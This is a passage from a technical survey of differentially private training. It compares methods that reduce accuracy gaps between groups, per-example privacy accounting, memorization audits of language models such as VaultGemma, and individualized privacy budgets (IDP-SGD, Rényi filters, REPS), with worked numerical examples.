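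Some researchers have changed DP-SGD itself instead of its settings. Xu, Du and Wu gave each group its own clipping threshold. At each step, their method counts how many examples in each group have gradients longer than a base threshold $C_0$, and adds noise to the counts to keep them private. The threshold for group $k$ is then

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ above } C_0}{\text{share of the whole batch above } C_0}\right).$$

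Suppose a batch has two groups of equal size and the base clipping threshold is 1. Gradient norms exceed this threshold for 60% of the examples in the first group and 20% in the second, or 40% of the whole batch, so the first group's threshold becomes 2.5 and the second's becomes 1.5. The group with more large gradients can then contribute more to the step.

On MNIST with few 8s, group-specific clipping lost 4.3 points of accuracy on the 8s and 2.8 on the 2s. Standard DP-SGD had lost 68.1 and 7.1 at the same privacy budget. A fairer comparison is with standard DP-SGD at a uniform clipping threshold of 5, which lost 11.0 and 1.5. Group-specific clipping therefore lost 6.7 fewer points on the rare digit and 1.3 more on the common one.

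The noise has to match the largest threshold, so it is larger than the other groups need and gives them stronger privacy than the budget guarantees. The method also needs a group label for every training example. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, could not get good overall accuracy with this method on three image datasets, including CelebA.

Kulynych and colleagues proposed importance sampling, which picks each example for a batch with a probability inversely proportional to its group's share of the data. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data and the average sampling rate is 1%, each member of the large group has about a 0.6% chance of entering a batch and each member of the small group has a 5% chance, so each group supplies half of the batch on average.

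Importance sampling, which draws minority examples more often, often fails in ordinary training because a large network can memorize the extra copies without getting better at new examples. Differential privacy limits memorization, so an improvement on the minority's training examples must largely carry over to new ones. On CelebA, with groups defined by sex and hair colour, importance sampling reduced the disparity by 40 to 60 points at privacy budgets from 2 to 12, while average accuracy fell by about 8 points.

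The method also needs group labels, and its privacy loss rises steeply when a group is very small, because the guarantee has to cover the examples that the algorithm samples most often. In the example with groups of 90% and 10%, the highest sampling rate is five times the average, so by the usual rule of thumb the noise multiplier would need to be about five times as large for the same budget. On wildlife photographs, where the smallest group was tiny, overall accuracy dropped sharply.

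### Remedies without group labels

Developers often lack group labels, and labels help only the groups that someone thought to record. For example, private networks tend to misread the digits of people who write a 1 with serifs, but no dataset has a label for these people.

Esipova and colleagues built DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant of DP-SGD, to preserve the direction of the average gradient. It scales all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, adjusts its threshold during training, and needs no labels. In their own experiments, with fixed settings, it raised accuracy and narrowed accuracy gaps on four datasets.

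The 2025 tests by Demelius and colleagues were less favourable. With both methods tuned, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a significantly smaller accuracy gap than standard DP-SGD on CelebA and MNIST but not on the other four datasets. It seldom did worse, so it remains a reasonable alternative. It may harm typical examples, because it shrinks their small gradients along with the large ones, making them weaker relative to the noise.

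Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, kept separate scaling for each example but replaced the hard limit with a smooth one. A gradient of length $\lVert g \rVert$ gets the new length

$$\lVert g \rVert \tanh\left(\frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right),$$

where the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. The new length never exceeds $C$, so the usual privacy guarantee still applies. The threshold $C$ also moves during training to keep a chosen share of the gradients below it.

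Soleymani and colleagues wanted to preserve differences between large gradients, but their formula does this only near the threshold. With $C = 1$, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 are scaled to about 0.79 and 0.82, whereas ordinary clipping would scale both to 1. Gradients of length 20 and 1,000, the pair they use to illustrate the flaw in ordinary clipping, are scaled to 0.999 and 1.000. At any given threshold, the formula also shrinks every gradient at least as much as ordinary clipping does. This is consistent with their experiments, in which smoothing with a fixed threshold did not consistently reduce the gaps. A moving threshold without smoothing did not reduce them significantly, but combining the two did.

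They tested the combination on clinical notes, intensive-care records and the Adult data at a privacy budget of 8. It had the smallest gap between groups in seven of nine comparisons, and it reduced the gap by up to 87% compared with standard DP-SGD and up to 48% compared with a moving threshold alone. These gaps are differences in loss, so the reductions do not measure how much the accuracy gaps changed. The combination's accuracy was up to 1% lower than with a moving threshold alone, and it needed extra tuning on data with small gradients.

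A smaller gap can also come with worse results for every group. On Adult, Soleymani and colleagues report a loss of 0.364 for women and 0.532 for men, a gap of 0.168. They compare this with the published figures for DPSGD-Global-Adapt, 0.18 and 0.39, a gap of 0.21. The newer method has the smaller gap but a higher loss for both women and men. The two studies used different training set-ups, so the figures do not establish which method is better, but they show why a gap should be reported with each group's results.

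### Typical and atypical members of a group

A group's average loss of accuracy gives little information about which members lose it. Suppose a dataset has 900 people in a majority, of whom 90 are atypical, and 100 in a minority, of whom 60 are atypical, and that private training lowers accuracy by 10 points for typical people and 30 points for atypical people in both groups. The majority then loses 12 points on average and the minority 22, which looks like the disparity that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported. Yet typical people account for 85 of the 130 correct answers lost, or 65%, which fits Luo and Li's finding.

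The two findings conflict only if typical examples also lose more per person. If typical people lost 15 points and atypical people 10, the majority in this example would lose 14.5 points and the minority 12. A larger loss for minorities would therefore be evidence against the stronger reading of Luo and Li's result if typicality were all that mattered. But group size can matter in other ways. For instance, a small group may have too few examples in each batch to outweigh the noise, which harms even its typical members. The group studies did not measure how typical each person was, so their results cannot be used to separate these effects.

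Group-specific clipping and importance sampling would help everyone in the minority, including the 40 typical members who may need help least. They would not help the 90 atypical people in the majority, who outnumber the 60 atypical people in the minority. A method that works example by example could help atypical people in both groups, but it would not guarantee equal average accuracy for the two groups.

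## Measurements of the privacy each example receives

Protecting some examples more than others requires knowing which ones are exposed. A uniform budget caps the leakage from every example but does not show how far below the cap each example's leakage is. The premise of targeted protection is that typical examples leak far less than the cap, so DP-SGD adds noise they do not need. Researchers have tested this premise by calculating a separate leakage limit for each example and by attacking trained models.

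### Leakage from a published average

The simplest case needs no neural network. Suppose a hospital publishes the average of $n$ patients' records, each with $d$ measurements, and an attacker wants to know whether a particular patient was among them. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, show that the success of the best possible attack depends on the patient's leakage score,

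$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $z_j$ is the patient's value for measurement $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that measurement's mean and standard deviation in the population. The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by how much the measurement usually varies. A blood-pressure reading 10 units above the mean adds 4 to the sum if the standard deviation is 5. It adds only 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20, because other patients' readings then vary enough to hide it.

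An attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. When $n$ and $d$ are large, the best attack has an advantage of $\Phi(\sqrt{m}/2) - \Phi(-\sqrt{m}/2)$. The table applies this formula to an average taken over 1,000 patients with 500 independent measurements each. The near patient is half a standard deviation from the mean on every measurement, and the far patient is two standard deviations away.

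| | Near patient | Far patient |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean | 125 | 2,000 |
| Leakage score | 0.125 | 2 |
| Best attacker's advantage | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.4% | 18% |
| Leakage score with added noise | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| Best attacker's advantage with added noise | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The far patient is four times as far from the mean, so the score is 16 times as high. Adding noise to the average divides both scores by the same factor. To lower the far patient's score to the near patient's original score, the hospital needs noise with 15 times the variance that the average already has from the random choice of patients. This noise also protects the near patient, who was already at little risk, and makes the published average much less accurate.

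Averaging only a random half of the records would halve both scores. For patients drawn at random, the mean score is $d/n$, so it increases with the number of measurements; in this example it is 0.5. Azize and Basu tested their formulas on simulated data with 1,000 records of 5,000 yes-or-no answers each, and the predicted attack success closely matched the simulated one.

How safe the near patient is depends on what the attacker knows. Azize and Basu assume an attacker who knows the population's means and variances but not the other records. An attacker who had the other 999 records could calculate the last one exactly, even if it was ordinary. Differential privacy protects people even against that attacker, so a low leakage score is a weaker assurance than a small privacy budget.

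Each step of DP-SGD also publishes a noisy average, here of clipped gradients from a random batch. Azize and Basu infer that a step leaks most about an example when the example's clipped gradient is far from the others, measured by the same scaled distance.

For trained networks, the memorization score plays a similar role. An attacker can guess "member" whenever the model gives an example its recorded label. The attack's true positive rate is the model's accuracy on the example when it was in the training set, and its false positive rate is the accuracy when the example was held out, so the attack's advantage equals the memorization score. *Why Train More?* (Choi, Tople and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound of this general kind and reports that attacks work better on highly memorized examples than on random members of underrepresented groups or random images from a different dataset.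 On highly memorized examples, an attack with fewer than 20 shadow models found every member at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Matching that on random examples often took more than 200 shadow models. Exposure therefore follows memorization more closely than group membership, which agrees with Luo and Li's finding that leakage rises with the memorization score.

An example with a low memorization score may still be unsafe, because training on it can change the model's confidence without changing its answer.

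### A separate epsilon for each example

*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much of the privacy budget each example uses. Standard accounting assumes that the length of every example's gradient equals the clipping threshold at every step, but many gradients are much shorter. If the threshold and the noise multiplier are both 1, a gradient of length 0.1 shifts the noisy sum by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An example whose gradients stay at that length gets the protection that standard accounting would give it with a noise multiplier of 10.

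Individual accounting runs alongside ordinary DP-SGD:

1. Measure the length of every example's gradient, and cap it at the clipping threshold.
2. Calculate the privacy cost of the step for an example with a gradient of that length, allowing for the chance that the batch does not include it.
3. Add the cost to the example's running total.
4. Convert each total into an individual $\varepsilon$ when training ends.

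The procedure does not alter training, so the uniform guarantee still holds. Measuring every gradient at every step would be very slow, so Yu and colleagues measured them a few times per pass through the data. Their estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with exact values for a random sample of 1,000 examples. Rounding each gradient's length to one of 100 values cut the remaining calculation on CIFAR-10 from more than seven hours to less than three seconds.

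The individual values ranged from 1.0 to the ceiling of 7.8 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.1 to 4.5 on a task that classified faces by gender.

| Dataset | 10% of examples are below | Median | Mean | 90% of examples are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 6.73 | 5.94 | 7.82 |

The measurements support the premise of targeted protection much more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, most examples used a small part of the budget and only about 3% reached the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, about 35% reached it and half of the examples had an $\varepsilon$ within about 14% of it, so by this measure a typical photograph had little protection beyond what the budget guarantees. Yu and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave more of the budget unused because the network soon fits most examples, and their gradients then shrink.

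The clipping threshold also affects how much privacy varies between examples, because a low threshold cuts most gradients to the same length. Part of this variation therefore comes from the developer's settings.

An example's $\varepsilon$ rose with its final training loss until $\varepsilon$ reached the ceiling. The correlation between $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9 on every dataset, and about the same on CIFAR-10 with thresholds five and ten times as high. Some of this correlation arises because badly predicted examples tend to have large gradients. The examples that a private network fits worst therefore also have the weakest privacy guarantees.

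If heavy noise stops the network from learning a typical photograph, the photograph's gradients stay large and keep using up the privacy budget. A photograph with a low memorization score in an ordinary network therefore may not have a low $\varepsilon$ in a private one, and typical examples may need some of the protection that lowers their accuracy.

### Groups with less accuracy and less privacy

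The pattern also holds for groups. In CIFAR-10, the average $\varepsilon$ was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. In the gender task, it was 35.1% higher for Asian faces, the group with the lowest accuracy, than for Indian faces, the group with the highest. Membership inference attacks by Yu and colleagues confirmed that the differences in $\varepsilon$ reflected differences in measured risk.

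Group size does not explain these gaps. The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size. In the face dataset, Asian faces were the smallest group, with about 2,000 images, but Indian faces were the second smallest, with about 2,800. The largest group, about 7,000 white faces, had neither the best nor the worst accuracy.

Remedies such as importance sampling give more weight in training to groups with low accuracy. Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the privacy gap, because an example with more influence on the model also leaks more. Suppose cats have an average $\varepsilon$ of 7 and automobiles 4.9. Doubling the chance that each cat enters a batch would raise the cats' $\varepsilon$ to about 14, by the usual rule of thumb. Doubling the noise would bring it back to about 7, but would also lower the automobiles' $\varepsilon$ to about 2.4, leaving the cats' almost three times as large.

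The warning is based on how the accounting works, and Yu and colleagues did not test it. Extra weight could also help the network fit the cats sooner, which would shrink their gradients and offset some of the added privacy loss. If an example's gradient already exceeds the clipping threshold, scaling up its loss before clipping does not change the clipped gradient, so a developer would have to sample the group more often or raise its threshold.

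Yu and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the groups with the highest individual budgets. This could reduce both gaps, because a model can learn each example more easily from the others when there are more of the same kind.

### Why many examples leak less than the bound

An individual $\varepsilon$ from this method describes one completed training run. The calculation treats the intermediate models as fixed, although each depends on random noise and on the example itself. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the resulting guarantee as weaker for this reason.

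Thudi and colleagues compare the models that training might produce from a dataset with those it might produce from the same dataset plus one example. Standard accounting adds up the largest possible privacy loss at each step. They prove that a form of average loss is enough to bound the total. The average is taken over the models that training is likely to reach and weighted towards those where the loss is higher. A developer can estimate it by repeating the training several times.

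The experiments applied the method to MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly at a uniform budget of 10. For some examples, the method's limit on privacy loss was more than ten times lower than the standard one. The improvement was larger on average for examples the network classified correctly, and most of it came in the second half of training. In the first few steps, the method gave worse limits than standard accounting.

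The study's title refers to its main intuition, that an example is safer when many others produce nearly the same gradient. The effect depends on whether the algorithm adds gradients or averages them. Suppose all 99 examples in a batch have the gradient $(1, 0)$, and a new example with the same gradient is added. The sum changes from $(99, 0)$ to $(100, 0)$, a shift of 1, but the average stays at $(1, 0)$, so an attacker who saw only the average would learn nothing about the new example.

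Standard DP-SGD sums the gradients and divides by a fixed number, so an example always shifts the result by the length of its own gradient, whatever else is in the batch. Similar examples help only indirectly, because training on them improves how the network handles this one and so shortens its gradient. For the true average, Thudi and colleagues found limits more than ten times lower than the standard ones for that rule, and larger batches lowered them further. But the worst case for an average is a batch of one, where adding a second example can move the result by the full clipping threshold. With an expected batch size of 128, a formal guarantee would need about 128 times as much noise as the usual rule, which makes the average impractical as a replacement.

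Less noise can sometimes protect an example better. For the best-protected tenth of MNIST examples, privacy loss was disproportionately lower with the noise for a budget of 10 than with the heavier noise for a budget of 1. This is probably because the network learned these examples faster under the lighter noise, and their gradients almost vanished.

These limits apply only to the dataset on which the researchers calculate them. An attacker who can control the other training examples could weaken an example's protection by removing its neighbours, and only the uniform budget covers this case. Yu and colleagues point out that honest deletion requests could also weaken the privacy of the people who remain.

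### Equal budgets and unequal memorization

Calculated limits are upper bounds on how much a model could leak about an example. A successful attack gives a lower bound, because the model must leak at least as much as the attack reveals. If an attack fails, the example may still be exposed to a better one.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, measured how much language models memorized when trained with the same privacy budget but different settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors, then asked each model what genre an author wrote in. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, adjusted the noise to keep $\varepsilon$ constant, and kept only the models that had learned the material well. At $\varepsilon = 8$, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model identified the right genre for more than 80% of the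 authors, while others identified few correctly.

This does not violate the guarantee, because the budget covers each training example separately and the training data for that result contained four paraphrased versions of the original material. A fact that appears in several examples has weaker protection than $\varepsilon$ suggests. Che and colleagues calculate how the limit on memorization loosens with each exact copy and show that it does so more slowly than multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the number of copies would imply.

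The models being compared had trained on the same data, so repetition alone cannot explain the differences. Hu and colleagues found that higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased memorization at a fixed budget, and that the learning rate had the largest effect. Developers make the same changes to improve accuracy. The differences between models grew with the budget, model size and the amount of data.

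The study shows that a developer cannot determine from $\varepsilon$ alone how much excess protection a model has. Two models with a budget of 8 could have very different amounts. The study compares models, not examples within one model, so it does not show that typical examples are safer than atypical ones.

Hu and colleagues also audited the models by planting artificial examples and using the models' losses on them to estimate a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. These estimates had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with the measured memorization. The researchers could not tell from this experiment whether the audit was too weak or the true $\varepsilon$ poorly predicts whether a model repeats secrets.

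### Tests that found no memorization

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. Its budget is at most 2, with $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data and compared its continuation with the next 50. The model produced no exact matches and no near matches, in which up to 10% of the text could differ. Every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, showed detectable memorization.

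The result is strong evidence that the model rarely repeats its training data, but weaker evidence about the most exposed passages. If the million passages were a simple random sample, finding no matches would make a memorization rate above about three in a million unlikely. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so even that rate would mean about 38,000 memorized sequences. The test also measured only repeated text, and a membership inference attack might detect passages that the model never repeats.

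The privacy protection made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

In a later experiment, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested exposed examples directly. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, including VaultGemma. Each secret appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each secret and tried to make the model produce the secret. The table shows the fewest repetitions at which the attack recovered at least half of the secrets.

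| Model | No privacy | Clipping only | DP-SGD, budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

With DP-SGD, the attack recovered no secrets from any model, even when a secret was repeated 50 times. The noise protected these secrets far better than the theory requires, because a budget of 5 for each copy guarantees practically nothing for 50 copies together.

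However, Noor and colleagues used one learning rate for all the models, and Hu and colleagues had found that the learning rate strongly affects memorization. The attack might have found some of the secrets with other settings and the same budget. Also, only 80 secrets were repeated 50 times, so the attack could have a true success rate of up to about 4% on such secrets and still find none.

Their other main finding is that scores based on a model's loss, including those from membership inference, separated the planted secrets from similar ones outside the training data but did not reliably identify which secrets the attack would recover. Che and colleagues prove that a limit on memorization scores does not by itself limit extraction, and that a model can memorize a text without an attacker being able to extract it. A developer who protects only the examples with the highest scores may therefore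 miss some that an attacker could recover word for word.

### Publishing and using individual budgets

Individual budgets can reveal private information. If a hospital published each patient's $\varepsilon$, a high value would suggest that the patient's record was unusual. The value would also depend on other patients' records.

Yu and colleagues describe two safer uses. The developer can tell each person only their own $\varepsilon$, which they prove causes no privacy loss for anyone else beyond that from training. The developer can also publish noisy statistics about the whole dataset. With an additional privacy budget of 0.1, they released the average and several quantiles with a mean error of about 1%. For MNIST, for example, the released median was 0.436, while the true median was 0.431.

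Using these measurements to change the training carries a further risk. Thudi and colleagues consider a developer who measures every example's exposure, removes the most exposed examples and trains again. Whether one person's record stays in the data depends on everyone else's records, and the budget for the second training run does not cover that dependence. The developer has to either limit how much any record can affect the selection and include the selection's privacy loss in the total, or fix each person's budget before looking at the data.

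## Methods that give each example its own formal protection

Individualized differential privacy sets a separate budget for each example, or for each person who contributes data, before training starts. An algorithm satisfies it if, for every example $i$ with budget $\varepsilon_i$, the differential privacy inequality holds with $\varepsilon_i$ in place of $\varepsilon$ for any two datasets that differ only in that example. If three people choose budgets of 1, 2 and 3, an algorithm with a uniform budget of 1 satisfies all three. Any algorithm that meets their individual budgets also satisfies a uniform budget of 3.

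The idea of giving each record its own formal protection predates its use in machine learning. Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015) called it personalized differential privacy. Their method randomly leaves out some records before an analysis starts, and is most likely to leave out those with strict budgets. Alaggan and colleagues (2016) instead rescaled each record before adding noise, so that records with looser budgets stand out more from the noise. In *Have it your way*, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) adapted both ideas to DP-SGD.

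### Budgets by request and budgets by exposure

Privacy budgets could vary with what people ask for or with how exposed their data are. Boenisch and colleagues base budgets on requests, citing surveys that divide people into groups wanting strong, average and weak protection, though in most of their experiments they assign budgets to training examples at random. The argument from memorization implies that budgets should instead depend on exposure, so atypical examples would get strict budgets and typical ones loose budgets, whatever their owners prefer.

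People who request stronger protection sometimes also have more exposed records. In *INO-SGD*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) expect patients with stigmatized diseases to ask for stronger protection, and some of these patients will also have unusual records. But someone may care a great deal about privacy despite having an ordinary record, or may not know that their record is rare. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) doubt that requests would vary much, arguing that people with no stake in a model's success would always choose the strongest protection available.

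Budgets that follow exposure raise a technical problem, because exposure depends on the data that the budgets are meant to protect. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, prove a well-known result that shows the difficulty. Suppose that replacing a record can also change its budget, and that the stricter of the old and new budgets limits the effect of the replacement. Any record can then be replaced with any other in two steps, by first replacing it with a record that has the strictest budget. If that budget is 0.5, each step changes an outcome's probability by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, so the two steps together change it by a factor of at most $e^{1}$. The algorithm therefore gives everyone a budget of 1, including people who would have accepted 8.

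Most formal methods avoid this result by attaching each budget to a person and comparing only datasets in which the budgets stay the same. Their guarantees do not cover what a budget reveals about the person it belongs to. Boenisch and colleagues therefore advise keeping budgets secret, which is feasible because only the party that trains the model needs them, and that party already has the data.

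### Unequal sampling rates and unequal thresholds

The method of Boenisch and colleagues, IDP-SGD, changes either how often DP-SGD samples an example or how much it clips the example's gradient. Both forms use Rényi differential privacy, a way of measuring leakage in which the costs of successive steps simply add up. Tian and colleagues give the total cost for example $i$ after $T$ steps as

$$\rho_i = \frac{2\,T\,\alpha\,q_i^2\,C_i^2}{s^2}.$$

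Here $q_i$ is the example's chance of entering each batch, $C_i$ is its clipping threshold, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the summed gradients. The order $\alpha$, a number above 1, sets how much weight the measure gives to the most revealing outcomes. The formula is an upper bound that applies when sampling rates are low and the noise is fairly heavy.

Training for 16,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1%, a threshold of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 4 uses a Rényi budget of $2 \times 16{,}000 \times 10 \times 0.01^2 \times 1^2 / 4^2 = 2$ at order 10. An example with a quarter of this budget needs half the sampling rate or half the threshold, because the formula squares both. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, with the best order for each case, this roughly halves the usual budget $\varepsilon$, from about 3.2 to about 1.6.

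The form with unequal sampling rates, called Sample, sets them as follows.

1. Choose the number of steps, the average sampling rate and the clipping threshold, as for ordinary DP-SGD.
2. Start with the noise that ordinary DP-SGD would need to give everyone the strictest budget.
3. For each budget, find the sampling rate that would use it up exactly at the last step.
4. If the average of these rates is above the planned average, reduce the noise slightly and repeat step 3.
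5. Train with the final noise level and rates.

The form with unequal thresholds, called Scale, keeps one sampling rate for everyone.

1. For each budget, find the noise multiplier that ordinary DP-SGD would need to give everyone that budget.
2. Average the reciprocals of these multipliers over all examples. The shared noise multiplier is one divided by this average.
3. Multiply the planned threshold by the shared multiplier and divide by the multiplier for the example's own budget. The result is the example's threshold.
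4. Train with these thresholds, adding noise equal to the shared multiplier times the planned threshold.

Suppose half of the examples have a strict budget that would require a multiplier of 4, and the other half have a looser one that would require 2. The shared multiplier is then about 2.67. With a planned threshold of 1, the strict half gets a threshold of 0.67 and the other half 1.33. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.67, a third less than the 4 needed under a uniform strict budget. For the strict half, the noise is still four times the threshold, so their protection is the same as under the uniform budget. By the cost formula, Sample would reach the same noise level by sampling the strict half at a rate of 0.67% and the other half at 1.33%, with a planned average of 1%.

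Under Scale, a stricter budget lowers an example's clipping threshold, which has no effect on gradients that are already short enough. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.67, for instance, leaves a gradient of length 0.3 unchanged. Under Sample, a stricter budget lowers the sampling rate, so the example appears less often regardless of its gradient's length. A well-fitted typical example, whose gradient is usually short, should therefore lose less influence under Scale than under Sample when its budget is strict.

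### Gains in accuracy

Boenisch and colleagues gave 34% of the training examples a budget of 1, 43% a budget of 2 and 23% a budget of 3. They compared the results with ordinary DP-SGD at a budget of 1 for every example, the loosest uniform budget that exceeds none of the individual budgets.

| Dataset | Uniform budget of 1 | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
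| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |

IDP-SGD's gain on CIFAR-10 fell from about 5 points to about 4 when 54% of the examples had the strictest budget and only 9% had the loosest. In four other tests with different networks and tasks, its gains ranged from 0.2 points on a language task with a pretrained model to 5.1 points on guessing the language of a surname.

In the results of Boenisch and colleagues, Sample did better in five of the six comparisons on image benchmarks and Scale did better in all four of the other tests, always by less than half a point. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampling approach as the more accurate of the two, which these results do not clearly support.

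Examples with stricter budgets were also better protected against a real attack. Boenisch and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 10 for half of the examples and 20 for the other half, then attacked the networks with LiRA. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.537 for the examples with the stricter budget and 0.581 for the others. Both values are low, but the difference in the attack's scores between the two halves was statistically significant.

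Cyffers and Ziani argue that giving everyone the strictest budget is too weak a baseline. A developer could instead drop the people with the strictest budgets and give everyone else one looser budget. Suppose 1,000 people each contribute a number between −½ and ½, and the developer wants to estimate the population's mean. One person has a budget of 0.01 and the rest have a budget of 1. By Cyffers and Ziani's formulas, the expected squared error is about 80 times as large with a uniform budget of 0.01 as it is with that person dropped and a budget of 1 for everyone else. The best personalized weighting they consider, which keeps everyone, does almost no better than dropping the person.

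They also prove limits on how much personalized weighting can reduce error. When some of the data are public and the rest share one budget, using a single budget for everyone, by either dropping people or adding noise, gives at most twice the error of the best personalized weighting. With two finite budgets, it gives at most four times the error. With many different budgets, there is no fixed limit, and personalization can help much more.

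These results are for averages, not neural networks, but they suggest comparing IDP-SGD with a simpler method. In the experiments above, a developer could have trained only on the 66% of examples with budgets of 2 or 3, using a uniform budget of 2. The gains in the table do not measure how much IDP-SGD improves on that method. The simpler method's drawback is that the model would learn nothing from anyone who asked for strong privacy.

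### Filters that drop examples when their budgets run out

A method can treat examples differently under a formal guarantee even when they all have the same budget. Many examples never use all of a uniform budget, and Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, developed a method that uses what remains. A filter tracks each example's privacy loss separately and drops the example when its budget runs out, while the others stay in training.

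When every step uses the whole dataset, each step adds $\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2 / (2s^2)$ to an example's privacy loss, where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of its clipped gradient. Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and ordinary accounting would end training after 100 steps. An example whose gradient reaches the threshold at every step drops out after 100 steps. An example with gradients of length 0.5 can stay for 400 steps, and one with gradients of length 0.1 can stay for 10,000.

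Standard theorems for adding up privacy losses do not apply here, because they require the developer to fix each step's privacy loss in advance, and an example's gradient at each step depends on the random results of earlier steps. Feldman and Zrnic prove that a running total still gives a valid guarantee if it can never exceed the budget. Dropping an example does not leak information about the others, because the decision depends only on its own gradients and on models that the guarantee already treats as public. The filter therefore limits each example's privacy loss during training, whereas individual accounting alone only measures it.

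Feldman and Zrnic tested the filter on MNIST with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The table shows accuracy with well-tuned settings and with a clipping threshold set too high.

| Budget | Tuned, no filter | Tuned, with filter | Threshold too high, no filter | Threshold too high, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 95.3% |

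The filter recovered most of the accuracy lost to a bad threshold at the two smaller budgets, but it never did as well as tuning the threshold without a filter. It is therefore most useful when tuning is impractical, for example when the data stay on users' own devices.

The gains are small partly because the examples with budget left tend to be the ones the network already fits, as Boenisch and colleagues point out, so more training on them helps little. Meanwhile, the network stops learning from the examples it finds hardest. Kaiser and colleagues add that networks forget examples after the filter drops them, and consider filtering largely impractical for this reason.

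Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela tightened the accounting for Gaussian noise in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022). In one of Feldman and Zrnic's settings, the tighter accounting allows 495 steps instead of 420 at the same budget. Koskela and colleagues also trained a network on intensive-care records to predict which conditions patients had. Once the filter started dropping patients, the average individual $\varepsilon$ became more equal between groups, but the network improved on the group it already performed best on and got worse on the others.

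Developers can combine filters with unequal budgets. Boenisch and colleagues gave half of the MNIST digits a budget of 0.30 and the other half 0.31, and reported 94.2% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for a filter at a uniform 0.30. This 0.6-point gain is surprisingly large, given that raising everyone's budget from 0.3 to 0.5 added only 1.3 points in Feldman and Zrnic's experiment. Boenisch and colleagues' comparison figures exactly match those Feldman and Zrnic published, so a difference in set-up may explain part of the gain.

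### Reducing the influence of outlying records

*Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents REPS, a method that bases each record's protection on its exposure. REPS produces artificial records that a hospital, for example, could publish in place of its patients' real ones. It gives unusual real records less influence on the artificial data.

1. Count how many records have each value of each feature, and add noise to the counts. This uses 10% of the privacy budget.
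2. Score each record by how rare its values are, according to the noisy counts.
3. Give a weight of 1 to records below the 90th percentile of scores, and smaller weights to records above it. The weights shrink exponentially as the scores rise.
4. Clip each record's contribution to the statistics that describe the data, multiply it by the record's weight, and add noise to the total. This uses the other 90% of the budget.
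5. Fit a simple statistical model to the noisy statistics and draw artificial records from it.

A record's leakage in step 4 is proportional to its weight. With a total budget of 4, the counts leak up to 0.4 about every record, and the statistics leak up to $3.6w$ about a record with weight $w$. A record with a weight of 0.25 therefore has a limit of $0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3$. The formal uniform guarantee is still 4, because the limit of 1.3 applies to a particular record in a particular dataset. That limit is a weaker guarantee than an individual budget fixed in advance.

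The developer can publish the noisy counts but has to keep the scores secret, because each record's score depends on the record's own values as well as on those counts.

REPS applies only half of the argument from memorization. It protects exposed records more, but typical records keep their full weight, so the noise cannot be lower than before. The method sacrifices some accuracy to protect outliers and does not restore the accuracy that typical records lose under a uniform budget.

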